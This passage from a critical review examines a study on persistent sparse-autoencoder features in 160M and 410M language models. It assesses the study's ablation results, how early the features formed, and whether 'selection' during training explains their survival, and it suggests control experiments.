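They did the same with two comparison groups of about the same size. One contained less persistent features with a similar place in the hierarchy, meaning that each was active on most of the tokens that activated many other features. The other contained "leaves", features at the bottom of the hierarchy, which tend to be active on few tokens.

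| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M model (95% interval) | Rise in loss, 410M model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent, similar place | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 means the model typically gives the right token about $e^{-0.9} \approx 41\%$ of the probability it gave before. This is good evidence for the first claim on the scale, because removing the persistent features changes the output and, in both models, did more damage than removing either comparison group.

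The added effect of persistence is less certain. In the smaller model, the intervals for the first two groups overlap between 0.51 and 0.90. This doesn't prove that the groups are equal, but Stecher and colleagues would need an interval for the difference between them to show that they differ, and they don't give one. In the larger model, those two groups are clearly separated, but ablating the leaves, which were supposed to provide a baseline near zero, did more damage than ablating the less persistent features. The smaller model showed the opposite order.

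Stecher and colleagues describe the gap between carriers and leaves in the smaller model as about 91-fold, but the divisor in that ratio is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model, ablating the carriers did about twice as much damage as ablating the leaves. The intervals reflect variation between passages of text but not how much the result might change with a different choice of comparison features. One part of the paper describes setting the ablated features to zero and another describes replacing them with their average, so it is unclear which was done.

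The evidence for the second claim is thin, because the experiment measured loss on general text and not a particular capacity. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 features by how easily they could be interpreted. Removing the 19 least interpretable, many of which respond to fragments of characters or symbols for unreadable text, raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001. Self-repair may be hiding some of what those 32 do, but on this evidence, persistence alone doesn't make most of these features important.

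### When the features formed

By step 1,000 of 143,000, 37 of the 51 features were present. The model's loss was still above 5 then, compared with about 2.9 at the end, so these features formed before most of its abilities did. But they appear early partly because of the definition, since a feature that must last through four of the six checkpoints can't first appear after step 40,000. There were also no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, so the study can't show what happened during the period in which Stecher and colleagues think selection occurred.

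About a third of the features were already weakly active at step 0, before training had changed any weights. Training can't have created these features by selection, though it may have strengthened or protected them later. Their early activity is hard to interpret, since Biderman and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders found plausible features in untrained models.

Stecher and colleagues didn't test whether learning needed the features. In their closest test, they took the direction in which each feature pushed the model's activity at step 1,000 and put it back into the finished model. This raised the loss by 0.96, slightly more than removing the features did, which shows that the finished model depends on the later directions.

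### What the claim about selection rests on

Stecher and colleagues suggest that the training text "may act as a selector" early on. They think features that are active on many kinds of token survive because they receive a learning signal from more places. Their main evidence is that broad features last longer. They ranked the smaller model's features at step 1,000 by how widely their activity was spread, and 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest.

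They could also partly predict which features would last. Their predictor ranked a future carrier above another feature from step 1,000 about four times in five. Four of its 37 most confident choices in the smaller model were right, whereas 37 random choices would usually have included none or one. In Biderman and colleagues' terms, this is progress in prediction, but a property can predict a feature's survival without being the reason for it.

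The features count as selected only if they survived *because* they lowered the loss. Broad features might survive for this reason, or they might be easier to recognise from one checkpoint to the next. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders with different random starts can learn different features from the same model. If narrow features vary most between autoencoders, many of them will seem to disappear even when the model hasn't changed. Training two autoencoders on the same checkpoint and counting how many narrow features match would show how serious this problem is.

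Researchers could run another check without retraining. They could take equally broad features from step 1,000, ablate each one to see whether it helps lower the loss, and check whether the useful ones last longer. If they don't, the case for selection is much weaker.

Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and doesn't establish what caused the features to form. They did not test the cause by changing the reward during the first 1,000 steps. To do so, a researcher could pick a few carriers and rerun those steps from the same starting weights, with the loss omitting predictions made at tokens where these features are normally active. A control run would omit the same number of predictions at random.

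If the chosen features failed to form or soon disappeared in the first run but not the second, training probably built or preserved them because they contributed to those predictions. If they lasted equally well in both runs, the result would be harder to interpret, because attention heads can carry a feature's information to later tokens, where it could still have lowered the loss. The researcher would have to block that route too before concluding that the features' usefulness didn't explain their survival.
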